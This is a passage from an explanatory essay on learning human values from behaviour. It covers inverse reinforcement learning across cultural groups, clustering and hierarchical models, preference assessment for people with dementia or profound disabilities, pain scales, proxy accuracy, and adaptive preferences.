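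Oliveira and colleagues then extracted every stretch of play from picking up an onion to putting it down in the first-round data. This gave 2,958 stretches, of which 476 ended with the onion on the bridge. They described each moment with 18 numbers, including the player's position and whether the other cook had an onion. They used a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL to learn one reward function from the Latino participants' data and another from the White participants'. For comparison, they learned two more, one from only the stretches that ended in sharing and one from only those that didn't.

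Onions in the player's own pot had a high value in both groups' reward functions. With that value set to 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino reward function and 0.08 in the White one. Oliveira and colleagues also divided the average reward per step while sharing by the average reward per step while cooking. This sharing ratio was higher for the Latino reward function.

To test whether the rewards would carry over to new situations, Oliveira and colleagues designed six new kitchens. Sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it in three kitchens, more in two, and about the same number in one. Without further training, the Latino reward function had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

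Oliveira and colleagues also invented a task in which a machine repeatedly decides whether to give one unit of money to a poorer neighbour. The machine starts with 5 units and the neighbour with 2. Both lose 1 or 2 units at every step, and the machine receives a much larger salary. They replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and kept the values of 0.27 and 0.08. Over 100 runs of 100 steps each, the machine with the Latino values donated more often.

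### How much do the groups explain?

The experiment shows that IRL can recover a difference between two groups' average behaviour in a game. It gives much weaker support for using a person's group to infer that person's values.

The differences within the groups were larger than the difference between them. The gap in average sharing was 0.10 onions per soup, while the standard deviation (the typical distance from the group's average) was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants. We calculate from these figures that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing. Guessing the average of each participant's own group, rather than the overall average, would reduce our typical error only from 0.242 to 0.238 onions per soup, so a machine could predict almost nothing about how much someone shares from ethnicity alone.

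Sex may explain part of the gap too. Men shared more than women, and this difference was larger than the one between the ethnic groups. The White sample was 78% female and the Latino sample 52%. Oliveira and colleagues found that Latino participants still shared significantly more after controlling for sex, age and politics. But they trained the reward functions on the unadjusted data, so the "White" reward function partly reflects that sample's high proportion of women. Within each group, people who moved more onions also supplied more of the data.

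The results from the new tasks are less impressive than they sound. The researchers linked onions to money by hand, and the two donating machines had the same reward except for the value assigned to the neighbour having money, so it is unsurprising that the machine with the higher value donated more. A real test would compare the machines with people, but the participants never played in the new kitchens or faced the donation task. Oliveira and colleagues say that such a test is needed, and that the machines would be culturally misaligned if people behaved differently.

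Participants recruited through Prolific received $2 for about ten minutes, regardless of how many soups they delivered, so sharing reduced their points but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the low stakes may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. A single minute of receiving help also changed how much people shared, so the first-round figures, like results from the ultimatum and dictator games, may partly reflect how participants interpreted the situation.

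Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, said in the University of Washington's announcement that the method should scale with more culture-specific data, and that a company could adjust a system to a culture's values before using it there. More data would give a more precise average for each culture, but it would not reduce the variation around that average, which accounted for nearly all the differences between these 300 people.

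### Groups found in the data

Researchers can instead group people by their behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, again assume that everyone understands each value in the same way, but look for a few sets of weights, each shared by a cluster of people. Their method starts with a guess and then repeats two steps.

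1. Assign each person to the set of weights that best reproduces that person's choices.
2. Adjust each set of weights to fit the people assigned to it, while keeping the sets distinct.

Because this procedure can get stuck on a poor answer, they sometimes add or remove a cluster at random and try again.

They judge the result by two measures. Representativeness is the share of each person's choices that the assigned weights reproduce, averaged over everybody. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar sets of weights disagree. With one cluster per person, representativeness would be as high as it can get, but many clusters would be nearly identical. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for a high value of

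conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

The researchers tried the method on a Swiss survey in which 388 rail travellers each made nine choices between two hypothetical journeys. The journeys differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. They assumed that the values guiding the choices were saving time, saving money and comfort. A single set of weights reproduced 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, and three sets reproduced 84.5%.

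| Main value of the cluster | Travellers (average of ten runs) | Weights on time, cost, comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% |

The clusters fit the data on trip purpose and income, which the method didn't use. Business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster but 9% of the sample. People on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost cluster but 8% of the sample, and people in that cluster also had lower incomes. But the method may have sorted journeys as much as people, because someone who pays for speed on a business trip may look for the cheapest ticket on a Saturday.

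Clustering improved the fit only slightly, by 3.8 percentage points, or about a third of a choice per traveller. Some gain would appear even if all the travellers had the same values, because the method gives each person whichever of three sets of weights best fits their nine choices, then measures the fit on those same choices. The number of clusters was also partly a matter of judgement. Two clusters scored best on the formula, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three because two hardly improved on one.

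A further result makes it harder to say how much these travellers differ. When the researchers dropped the named values and fitted one unrestricted neural network to everybody, it reproduced 96.4% of the choices. People may scarcely differ, and the three named values may have been too crude. But because each traveller compared different journeys, a flexible enough model can also explain any difference between two people as a difference between the journeys they saw. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to offer different people the same choices.

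Representativeness is also an average, so it can be high even when the weights fit a minority badly. If a set of weights reproduced 90% of the choices of 90 people and 40% of the choices of another 10, representativeness would be 85%, slightly higher than in the Swiss study.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of actions. The researchers tested it on simulated agents with known weights, using comparisons held out of the training data. In the firefighting simulation, 15 agents had five different sets of weights. The new method found four or five clusters and scored 96.8% on representativeness, compared with 92.2% for an existing algorithm. In a driving simulation, where agents weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort, the new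 method scored 90.8% and the existing algorithm 89.0%.

The driving simulation contained 28 agents with 14 different sets of weights, but the method found only four to six clusters. It still predicted most of the agents' preferences, so the agents it merged probably behaved much alike. Merging them is reasonable for prediction but less satisfactory for finding out what each agent values, because a rare set of weights can be absorbed into a neighbouring cluster without lowering average accuracy much. The method sometimes made the opposite mistake and learned two different sets of weights that led to the same behaviour.

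Researchers don't have to set the number of clusters, or a maximum, in advance. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method that uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a new cluster. The method assigns each observed sequence of actions to a reward function that could have produced it, adds new reward functions as needed, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The data then influence the number of clusters, but the researcher still sets how readily new ones appear.

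### Describing a person's values in words

Weights on three values can't capture much of what makes people different. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes people's values in ordinary language instead. One language model takes some of a person's ratings, for example of whether various comments are offensive, and writes a short description, called a value profile, of the values that might explain them. A second model predicts the person's other ratings from this profile alone.

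Sorensen and colleagues measure how much information a profile contains by comparing predictions made with and without it. In an invented example, a model typically gives a person's actual answer a probability of 0.50 when given no information about the person, 0.60 when given the person's other ratings, and 0.57 when given only the profile. The information in the ratings is ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.182, and the information in the profile is ln(0.57/0.50) = 0.131, so the profile retains 72% of the information in the ratings.

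On the four largest of the six datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the ratings. One of the four, ValuePrism, isn't evidence about people, because its "raters" are written values, rights and duties. Five of the six datasets recorded people's demographic characteristics, and in four of these the profiles were more informative than all the characteristics combined. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, where people's politics predicted their answers very well.

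Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into clusters that each shared one profile. Two clusters kept 60% of the information in DICES, a dataset of toxicity ratings, and 51% in OpinionQA. In OpinionQA, the clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the method had no data on anyone's politics. In DICES, a division into four clusters split every demographic group, and the clusters differed mainly in how sensitive people were to offensive language in general. Together with the cooking game, this suggests that researchers should recruit people from many demographic groups but shouldn't assume that people's values differ along demographic lines.

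Clustering kept much less of the information on hate speech. Sorensen and colleagues say they can't easily tell whether their method missed the right clusters or whether people's views on the subject don't fall into a few types.

People can read their profiles and object to them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest also letting people edit their profiles, so that they can reject values that their ratings seem to imply. But a profile can predict well and still be wrong about the person. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values may explain the same ratings, in which case the first model's choice between them may be a guess. They also checked that the profiles affect predictions in an understandable way. Given two profiles and two predictions, another language model matched them correctly between 80% and 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the second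 model's predictions follow the profile, but not that the profile describes anyone's reasons. The method also starts from people's ratings, so it has not yet been shown to describe someone's values from everyday behaviour.

### A hierarchical model

Clustering treats two people as either identical or unrelated, which a hierarchical model avoids. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), an early application of hierarchical models to IRL, considers several experts who attempt the same task but differ in their preferences and biases. It infers each expert's preferences and how preferences vary across the population.

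The simplest version needs only one formula. Suppose the effects of noise on different residents follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation t. If a resident's own record gives an estimate y with standard error s, the best combined estimate is

(y/s² + m/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

This is an average of y and m that gives more weight to whichever is more precise. For the resident with 20 suppers, y is 2.234 and s² is 1.101 before rounding. If noise has an average effect of 0.8 on residents in general, with a standard deviation of 0.5, her estimate becomes

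(2.234/1.101 + 0.8/0.25) / (1/1.101 + 1/0.25) = 5.229/4.908 = 1.07

Noise now multiplies her odds of eating alone by about three instead of nine. Statisticians call this movement towards the mean "shrinkage". Her own record gets only 19% of the weight because 20 suppers give little information about her and most other residents are fairly close to 0.8. With ten times as many evenings and the same pattern of behaviour, s² would fall to 0.110, her record would get 69% of the weight, and the estimate would be about 1.8.

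The mean and spread come from the other residents' records here, though they can also come from theory. The residents' estimates vary partly because the residents differ and partly because each estimate is imprecise. If the estimates have a variance of 1.35 and imprecision accounts for 1.10 of it, the remaining 0.25 is real variation, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. If all the residents had been the same, the remainder would have been close to 0, and the model would have moved every estimate nearly all the way to the mean. The 11 residents who only seemed to enjoy a lively room would then not have looked like a separate group.

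The table shows the typical error of three models in this example, assuming the bell curve is right, its mean and spread are known, and every resident's record is equally precise.

| Model | 20 evenings each | 200 evenings each |
|---|---|---|
| The population mean for everybody | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A separate estimate for each person | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Hierarchical | 0.45 | 0.28 |

With 20 evenings, separate estimates are much worse than giving everyone the same value, and the hierarchical model is only slightly better than the shared value. Most of its advantage comes with longer records, so researchers who want to learn how individuals differ can't make up for very short records by choosing a better model.

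Shrinkage reduces the typical error, but it can make the error larger for unusual people. Suppose the true effect of noise on this resident is 2.23, perhaps because her hearing aid amplifies it. After 20 evenings, the hierarchical model would estimate 1.07 on average, less than half the true effect. The typical error in her estimate would be about 1.18, compared with 1.05 if the observer had used her record alone. A care home may also be most likely to overlook the needs of people far from the average.

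A hierarchical model doesn't separate strength of preference from consistency of choice either, so the spread of 0.5 mixes differences in both.

One remedy for the unusual resident is to add groups to the hierarchical model, so that each person's estimate moves towards the mean for similar people. Suppose noise has an average effect of 2.0 on residents with hearing aids, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. Her estimate is then (2.234/1.101 + 2.0/0.25) / 4.908 = 2.04, instead of 1.07. Both calculations use the same 20 suppers, so the difference comes entirely from the people the observer compares her with. The observer can make the second comparison only if enough people with hearing aids took part.

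## What can behaviour show about people who cannot speak for themselves?

Most people can correct an observer who misreads their choices. A care home resident who avoids the dining room, for example, can explain that her hearing aid makes the noise painful. Infants, people with profound intellectual disabilities and people with advanced dementia usually can't explain their choices, so we have to learn about their preferences from what they do or from people who know them. Relatives of a woman with dementia may remember opinions she once expressed, but an infant has not yet put an opinion into words, and a man with a profound intellectual disability may never have done so.

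Much of the practical work comes from applied behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology that tries to change what people do by changing what happens afterwards. Behaviour analysts teach a skill by rewarding the person for using it, so they run tests called preference assessments to learn what that person finds rewarding.

### Offering things singly or in pairs

The simplest preference test offers one item at a time. Pace, Ivancic and colleagues repeatedly offered 16 items to six people and recorded which ones each person approached (*Assessment of stimulus preference and reinforcer value with profoundly retarded individuals*, 1985). But some people approach almost everything, so this test can't show what they like best. Fisher, Piazza and colleagues offered items in pairs to four people with severe or profound disabilities, and gave them only the item they approached first (*A comparison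 of two approaches for identifying reinforcers*, 1992). The paired test showed clearer differences in preference between items.

The *Paired Stimulus (PS) Preference Assessment Session Description* is a protocol from Kennedy Krieger, an American institute that treats children with developmental disabilities. It has roughly these steps.

1. Choose 6 to 12 items that the child seems to like, interviewing carers if necessary.
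2. Let the child try each item for a few seconds.
3. Hold up two items, two feet apart, and wait five seconds.
4. If the child approaches one, hand it over for about 30 seconds and put the other out of sight. If the child approaches neither, let the child try both again and repeat the offer once.
5. Continue until every item has appeared with every other.
6. For each item, work out the percentage of its appearances in which the child both approached and used it.

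With 12 items there are 66 pairs, and each item appears 11 times. Clinicians generally treat a score above 80% as a strong preference. Reaching, leaning, smiling and three seconds of steady looking can all count as an approach, so the test can work even with a child who can hardly move. The same signs could be used with an infant, but looking is ambiguous because babies also stare at things that surprise them.

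When a child chooses between items in pairs, the scores show only how the items compare with each other. Each pair has one winner, so if the child always chooses, the items win exactly 50% of their pairings on average, whether the child loves them all or can barely tolerate them. A child who dislikes both items can refuse them, but one who picks the less unpleasant will appear to have a favourite. Offering items one at a time is better for detecting a general lack of interest, because a child who likes none of them can ignore them all.

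### Does the chosen item work as a reward?

Reaching for an item doesn't show how much a person wants it, so behaviour analysts make the item depend on a simple action, such as pressing a switch, and see whether the person performs that action more often. Pace and colleagues found that the items people had approached most often usually worked as rewards. Fisher and colleagues let people choose between actions that earned different items. To predict which action people would perform more often, a preference test that offered two items at a time worked better than one that offered a single item.

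Other researchers have found that low-ranked items can also work as rewards when nothing better is available. A low rank therefore doesn't show that a person dislikes something or wouldn't miss it.

The method also fails some of the people who most need it. Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessment & Research* summarises a 1996 experiment with people who had profound multiple disabilities. Rewards worked only for some of the people who had approached at least one item on 80% or more of the trials. Rewards worked for nobody in a group with long-standing difficulties in training, who differed from the others in how much they moved and how quickly they responded. Some of them may have wanted an item but been unable to respond in time, which an observer could mistake for indifference.

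A person may show signs of distress even when an item works as a reward. *Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components for an Adolescent* (2025) describes Gerard, who often injured himself. The researchers measured how often he directed his gaze. He did so 0.35 times a minute when he had free access to several items and to attention, and 1.20 times a minute when gazing earned him music, so music worked as a reward. But he injured himself 1.15 times a minute with free access, and between 1.67 and 10.06 times a minute when he had to earn the items. Perhaps having to earn them upset him, or sitting at the table did, since the researchers later moved him to an inflatable chair to try to reduce the injuries. His gaze was good evidence that he wanted the music, but it didn't show that the sessions were good for him.

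### Choices by people with dementia

*Preference for leisure items over edible items in individuals with dementia* (Lucock, Sharp and Jones, 2020) used the paired test with seven care-home residents. Each resident had four things to eat or drink and four activities, such as a jigsaw or family photographs. Every pair appeared twice, so each resident had 56 trials. Six of the seven residents liked an activity best. Overall, when an activity was paired with food or drink, the residents chose the activity 69.7% of the time.

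An earlier experiment with 14 people with moderate to severe dementia had the same result, whereas people with intellectual disabilities generally prefer food. We therefore can't assume that findings about one group of people who have trouble communicating apply to another. The results also don't show that dementia causes the preference for activities. Lucock and colleagues had no comparison group, and they point out that other older people may share the preference.

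They also left six of the residents with their highest-, middle- and lowest-ranked activities, usually for five minutes each. Four spent the most time on their highest-ranked activity. But one resident, Maria, spent about 30 seconds longer on her lowest-ranked activity than on her highest-ranked one. Her preferred activity therefore depends on whether we judge by what she picked or by how long she kept at it.

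All seven residents could still speak, although not always to the point, and their remarks show how easily an observer could misread a silent person's choices. Several residents politely asked the experimenter to choose or offered the food to others first, and some said they did not want to seem greedy. A member of staff who didn't know about the study joked that one resident was always "stuffing your face". Edith, the only resident who liked food best, thought she was taking part in a taste test for market research. Frank turned down tea because he could have it at any time and took the chance to have something scarcer, but without his explanation he might have seemed to dislike tea.

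### When carers choose the options

In preference assessments, someone other than the person being assessed usually decides what to offer. Lucock and colleagues drew up their lists by talking to the residents, their families and staff, with the help of an inventory of pleasant activities. This saves time because carers often know what a person likes, but a favourite left off the list will not be found.

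*Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* (Bigwood, Staples and Sharp, 2026) studied four people with dementia and found that one woman's top choice was something neither she nor her carers had named beforehand. *Increasing Indexes of Happiness Among People with Profound Multiple Disabilities* (Green et al., 1997) compared staff opinion with systematic testing for three adults. The adults showed signs of happiness more consistently with the items they preferred in tests than with the items staff thought they liked. Both studies are very small, but they give reason to doubt that carers' lists of what a person likes are complete.

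Suppose a home could offer 40 activities and the carers suggest 8. If they picked at random, the resident's favourite would be missing 80% of the time. They presumably do much better than that, but the scores for those 8 activities can't show how much better, because if her favourite is missing, another activity takes first place, perhaps with a score of 90%.

We can conclude from such a test that she preferred painting to sorting that day, but not that painting is what she would most like to do or that the home offers enough. Researchers could learn more by adding items that nobody suggested, giving her an easy way to refuse both options, and noting what she goes to unprompted. The same caution applies to interpreting everyday behaviour in a care home, where staff decide the menu, the timetable and which doors are locked.

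### Signs of happiness

Choices show what a person wants, which may differ from what the person enjoys. Green and Reid (1996), in *Defining, Validating, and Increasing Indices of Happiness*, tried to measure enjoyment more directly in five people with profound multiple disabilities. They counted expressions and sounds that people without disabilities usually make when happy, such as smiling and laughing, and those they usually make when unhappy.

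The measure passed three checks. Participants showed more signs of happiness with their most preferred items and more signs of unhappiness with their least preferred ones. Counts of these signs agreed with practitioners' ratings of how happy each person was. Classroom staff then increased the signs of happiness by changing the activities. Ivancic et al. (1997), in *A REPLICATION TO INCREASE HAPPINESS INDEXES*, repeated the programme with four people and succeeded with three.

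The practitioners' ratings are the weakest of these checks, because the practitioners may have relied on the same smiles the researchers counted. The other two are more informative, since smiling at something and reaching for it are different behaviours. When they agree, we have more reason to think the person both wants and likes the thing.

Using one list of signs for everyone can also miss a person's mood. *Defining and Measuring Indices of Happiness and Unhappiness in Children* reports that many later studies looked for the same smiles and cries in every participant, although people with disabilities may express their moods in their own ways. For example, one child might hum when content, while another might go very quiet. Observers who know the child could list such signs and test each one against things the child clearly likes and dislikes, but observers often give different ratings.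 *Beyond benchmarks* (2026), a review about children with developmental disabilities, cites a recommendation to use several observers and several methods.

Judging how well someone's life is going from signs of happiness is even harder. Ballard and Chapman (2026), in *Characterisation of Quality of Life*, reviewed 31 publications about adults with profound intellectual disabilities. They found no agreed definition of a good or poor quality of life for this group, and found that existing scales were not sensitive enough to detect the effects of health care. On an objective list theory, a person who smiles all day in a bare room may still lack much of what makes a life go well.

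### Signs of pain

*Invariance of the PAINAD Scale Between the Black and White Residents* states that about half of people with dementia experience pain and that carers often fail to recognise it. PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia) is one of the best-studied tools for detecting such pain. Its designers drew on several sources, including FLACC, a scale nurses use for infants and young children. They tested PAINAD on 19 severely impaired patients, according to *Pain in elderly people with severe dementia*.

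An observer spends about two minutes scoring five things from 0 to 2: breathing, sounds such as moaning, facial expression, body language, and how easily the person can be consoled. A total of 2 or more out of 10 counts as pain. This threshold is low enough that other kinds of distress can reach it. Suppose a fire alarm frightens a resident, who tenses up and then relaxes when a carer talks to her. She can score one point each for her facial expression, her body language and needing to be consoled, and her total of 3 would count as pain even though she is not in pain.

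The scale can also miss pain. Someone whose illness has stiffened her facial muscles may never grimace, and a resident with a bad hip may look comfortable while she keeps still. Observers therefore often score people during movement as well as at rest.

Observers using PAINAD usually agree on scores. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a 2022 review that found 12 studies of the scale, gives agreement figures between 0.79 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But *Measures to assess commonly experienced symptoms for people with dementia* cites one study in which agreement was 0.80 during movement and only 0.24 at rest. If nearly everyone observed scores 0 or 1 at rest, even small disagreements can make this figure very low.

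Agreement between observers doesn't show that they are right. PAINAD scores correlate with other measures of pain at 0.48 to 0.88, but many of those measures are also observer scales. A fall in scores after effective pain relief would be more convincing, although a drug that made patients drowsy could also lower them. The 2022 review found inadequate evidence that the scale detects such changes, or that it works equally well across cultures. If a person can still answer a question about pain, it makes sense to ask as well as observe.

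### Reading faces with a camera

Software can reduce the differences between observers. PainChek is a phone app that analyses a person's face through the camera and combines the result with a checklist that a carer fills in. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (2025) compares the app with two observer scales, PAINAD and the Abbey Pain Scale, in patients with dementia. It includes PAINAD because nobody had yet checked the app against it.

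This kind of comparison can show whether the app could replace a trained observer, but not whether either of them detects pain, since both could mistake fear for pain. The 2022 review reports almost perfect agreement (0.94) between trained coders who record which facial muscles move, but their results correlated with other measures of pain at only 0.12 to 0.46. Software that matched the coders exactly would still be a weak guide to pain if it used the face alone. That is a good reason for PainChek to include a checklist, although the carer's judgement then affects the result again.

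### How well do proxies know?

When behaviour isn't enough, doctors and researchers often turn to a proxy, someone who decides or reports on another person's behalf. To test proxies, researchers describe an imaginary illness to people who can still answer and ask what treatment they would want. They separately ask a relative or other proxy to predict the answers.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies were right about 68% of the time. Proxies whom the patients had chosen did no better than relatives who were next in line by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, gives a similar median of 71% for dementia and comparable conditions, with results ranging from 33% to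 100%.

These percentages make proxies look more perceptive than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. In one scenario, patients could have a drug called tPA or no treatment. Patient and proxy both said yes to the drug in 191 pairs and both said no in 1 pair, so they agreed 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients and 97.5% of the proxies said yes. If each proxy's answer had been paired with a random patient's, they would have agreed

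0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 95.1%

of the time. A statistic called kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18

That is only slightly better than chance. Only 5 patients refused the drug, and the proxies identified 1 of them. In another scenario, 43 patients would have joined a randomised trial, and their proxies predicted this for 9. The proxies mostly knew what people in general want, but they were poor at recognising when their own relative wanted something different.

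If so, a general rule should do about as well as a proxy, and Shalowitz and colleagues found one that did. Their rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could make the comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the 68% in the full review, probably because these scenarios were easier. Like a hierarchical model with no data on the individual, the rule relies entirely on the population. It is therefore wrong about everyone with an unusual preference, such as a person who wants treatment even in a permanent coma. Shalowitz and colleagues propose adding data on how preferences vary with characteristics such as age and religion.

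The evidence is mixed on whether talking about treatment beforehand makes proxies more accurate. The 2006 review found no improvement, and *I Wish I Knew* (2025) concludes that planning ahead does not easily make partners more accurate. But the 2024 review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. Proxies' own wishes may also reduce their accuracy. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

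Over 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned treatment to keep someone alive, and a daughter who guesses wrongly about resuscitation may still know that her mother likes the radio on. The studies also included only patients who could answer for themselves. Someone who has never been able to speak cannot give an answer to compare with the proxy's, so researchers can only compare the proxy's opinion with the person's behaviour, as in the test of staff opinion.

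### Will and preferences, or best interests?

Someone has to make decisions for people whose wishes are unclear. Many legal systems base these decisions on the person's best interests. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that best interests is the wrong standard for disabled adults. It said that if serious efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

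The two standards overlap. In England and Wales, for example, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone making a best-interests decision to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. But the decision-maker may decide against those wishes, whereas under the committee's standard the aim is to follow them.

The main argument for the committee's standard is that people have long used "best interests" to overrule disabled people in ways they would not accept for themselves. A care home might decide that an early bedtime is good for a resident when it mainly suits the night staff. If the staff must instead interpret what the resident wants, they have to look for evidence, such as whether she resists going to bed. People who apply the standard also don't have to choose between theories of welfare.

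The main argument against relying on the "best interpretation" of a patient's wishes is that it may be little more than a guess. Proxies are bad at recognising unusual wishes and partly follow their own, so the interpretation could be the proxy's opinion presented as the patient's. A best-interests decision is at least openly someone else's judgement, and some proxies prefer to decide that way. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* asked 26 experienced proxies about software that would predict a patient's wishes from data on other people. Twenty-one supported the idea, though a major theme of the interviews was that proxies should keep the final say. The other five would not use the software because they decided according to the patient's best interests.

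The committee's standard also leaves open which evidence of a person's wishes should count most. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian with advanced dementia picks the ham sandwich in nine trials out of ten. She clearly prefers ham now, but her will, in the sense of her settled commitments, seems to have been to avoid meat. Her choices could mean that she has changed her mind or that she no longer recognises ham as meat, so whoever interprets them must rely on a normative assumption to decide between the two.

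The best-interests standard has an advantage when a choice is dangerous, because it lets carers consider harm directly. If Gerard's sessions with music kept causing more injuries, carers could stop those sessions even though he wanted the music. A supporter of the committee's standard could reply that when Gerard hurts himself, he may also be expressing what he wants, perhaps for the session to end.

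For small, repeated and harmless choices, the two standards will usually recommend the same thing, and behaviour is often good enough evidence to act on. If a resident keeps choosing the jigsaw over the crossword, staff should give her the jigsaw. But they can learn almost nothing from those choices about whether she would want doctors to restart her heart.

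## Does behaviour under hardship show what is good for a person?

Care-home staff decide much of what residents can choose. Poverty, violence and dependence also restrict people's choices, including those of people who can speak perfectly well. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with an abusive husband. She depended on him, so her only alternative was probably a poor and insecure life. An observer who knew only that she stayed might infer that she preferred the marriage to life outside it. Her staying does suggest that she preferred it to the life available to her, but it doesn't show that the marriage was good for her.

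### When the observer imagines a longer menu

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying is worth 2 to a woman in Vasanti's position, leaving with no income is worth 1, and leaving with an income and a safe home is worth 5. Only the first two options are open to her. By the logit formula, with c set to 1, the chance that she stays is

e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) = 73%

Out of 100 women with the same wants and the same two options, about 73 would stay. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that the women who left had an income and a safe home, and that the others could have had them too. The observer calculates ln(73/27) ≈ 1 and concludes that staying is worth 1 more to these women than a safe and independent life, when it is actually worth 3 less. If the safe alternative became available, the observer's model would predict that 73% would still stay, but only about 5% would.

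The model treats an option the women never had as one they turned down, as with the resident who couldn't open the garden door. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

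Freedman and colleagues measured the damage with simulated people crossing a grid partly covered in lava. An algorithm inferred each person's rewards once from the correct list of possible routes and once from a wrong list. The researchers then compared the routes it would choose for the person in each case. The difference, which they call regret, averaged close to zero when the person's best route had really been available. When the best route existed only on the algorithm's list, average regret was 0.23 if that list also contained every route the person did have, and 2.06 if it left some out. Most errors did no harm, but the worst produced a regret of 24.7.

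In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes available and took the least bad one. The algorithm's list omitted the worse route she had avoided and included several better ones that were unavailable to her. Her route was therefore the longest on the list and crossed the most lava, so the algorithm inferred that she wanted long routes and lava. An observer who can think only of better lives than Vasanti's could similarly conclude that she wanted the hardships in hers.

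Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list of the options a person had, because a long list is more likely to include the bad options the person avoided. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends underestimating what people can do. In its example, a clumsy user tries to show a robot how to carry a cup but keeps tipping the cup over. If the robot assumes the user could have held the cup upright, it infers that the user wanted to spill the drink. Both recommendations are for designers who have to guess what a person's options were. Someone studying real people can often find out by asking what a woman would earn on her own, who would take her in and what would happen to her children.

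### Wants that shrink to fit

Even an accurate list of options can't show how a person would rank the options missing from it, and she may have stopped wanting them. In *Sour grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't reduce his welfare. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

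Elster defines adaptive preferences narrowly. According to Nussbaum, he excludes preferences that people change through learning, deliberate self-discipline or manipulation by others. Adaptive preferences form without the person noticing and tend to reverse when circumstances do, as when someone prefers the city while living there and the country after moving. The definition also concerns only how a preference arose and, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out, doesn't refer to any objective standard of well-being.

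Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a preference is adaptive. Three foxes may walk past the same grapevine for different reasons. One still wants the grapes but has given up jumping, another has persuaded himself that they are sour, and the third has never liked grapes. If someone lowers the vine, the fox who gave up will eat, and the one who dislikes grapes will walk on. The fox who thinks they are sour may also walk on, until he happens to taste one.

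The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who had never had much to give up. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), he argues that people at the bottom of society limit their desires to what is feasible, because wanting more would lead to disappointment. He imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content, and he denies that this person is doing well. He also notes that people can still value something after learning to be happy without it, so their contentment doesn't show that their values have changed.

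Nussbaum reports a survey that Sen uses as evidence. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers asked people near Calcutta about their health. 45.6% of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although Indian widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. People's answers can therefore differ greatly from their circumstances, but this doesn't mean the widows had stopped wanting to be well, since they might have had good reasons not to complain to an interviewer.

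Sen's objection applies most directly to methods that compare how strongly different people desire things. Choices alone don't allow that comparison, but he thinks they partly reflect desires, so the problem affects them too. A woman who has given up hope of seeing a doctor won't walk to the next village to find one, and a record of her movements would suggest she doesn't need one.

### Correcting preferences with a list

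Nussbaum thinks Elster's account condemns too many preferences. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, and she gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. These changes resemble the fox's, but she sees nothing wrong with them. In her view, a woman's acceptance of hunger is different because the woman has given up adequate food, which everyone has a right to, whereas nobody has a right to be a great singer. To tell the two kinds of case apart, we need an account of what people have a right to.

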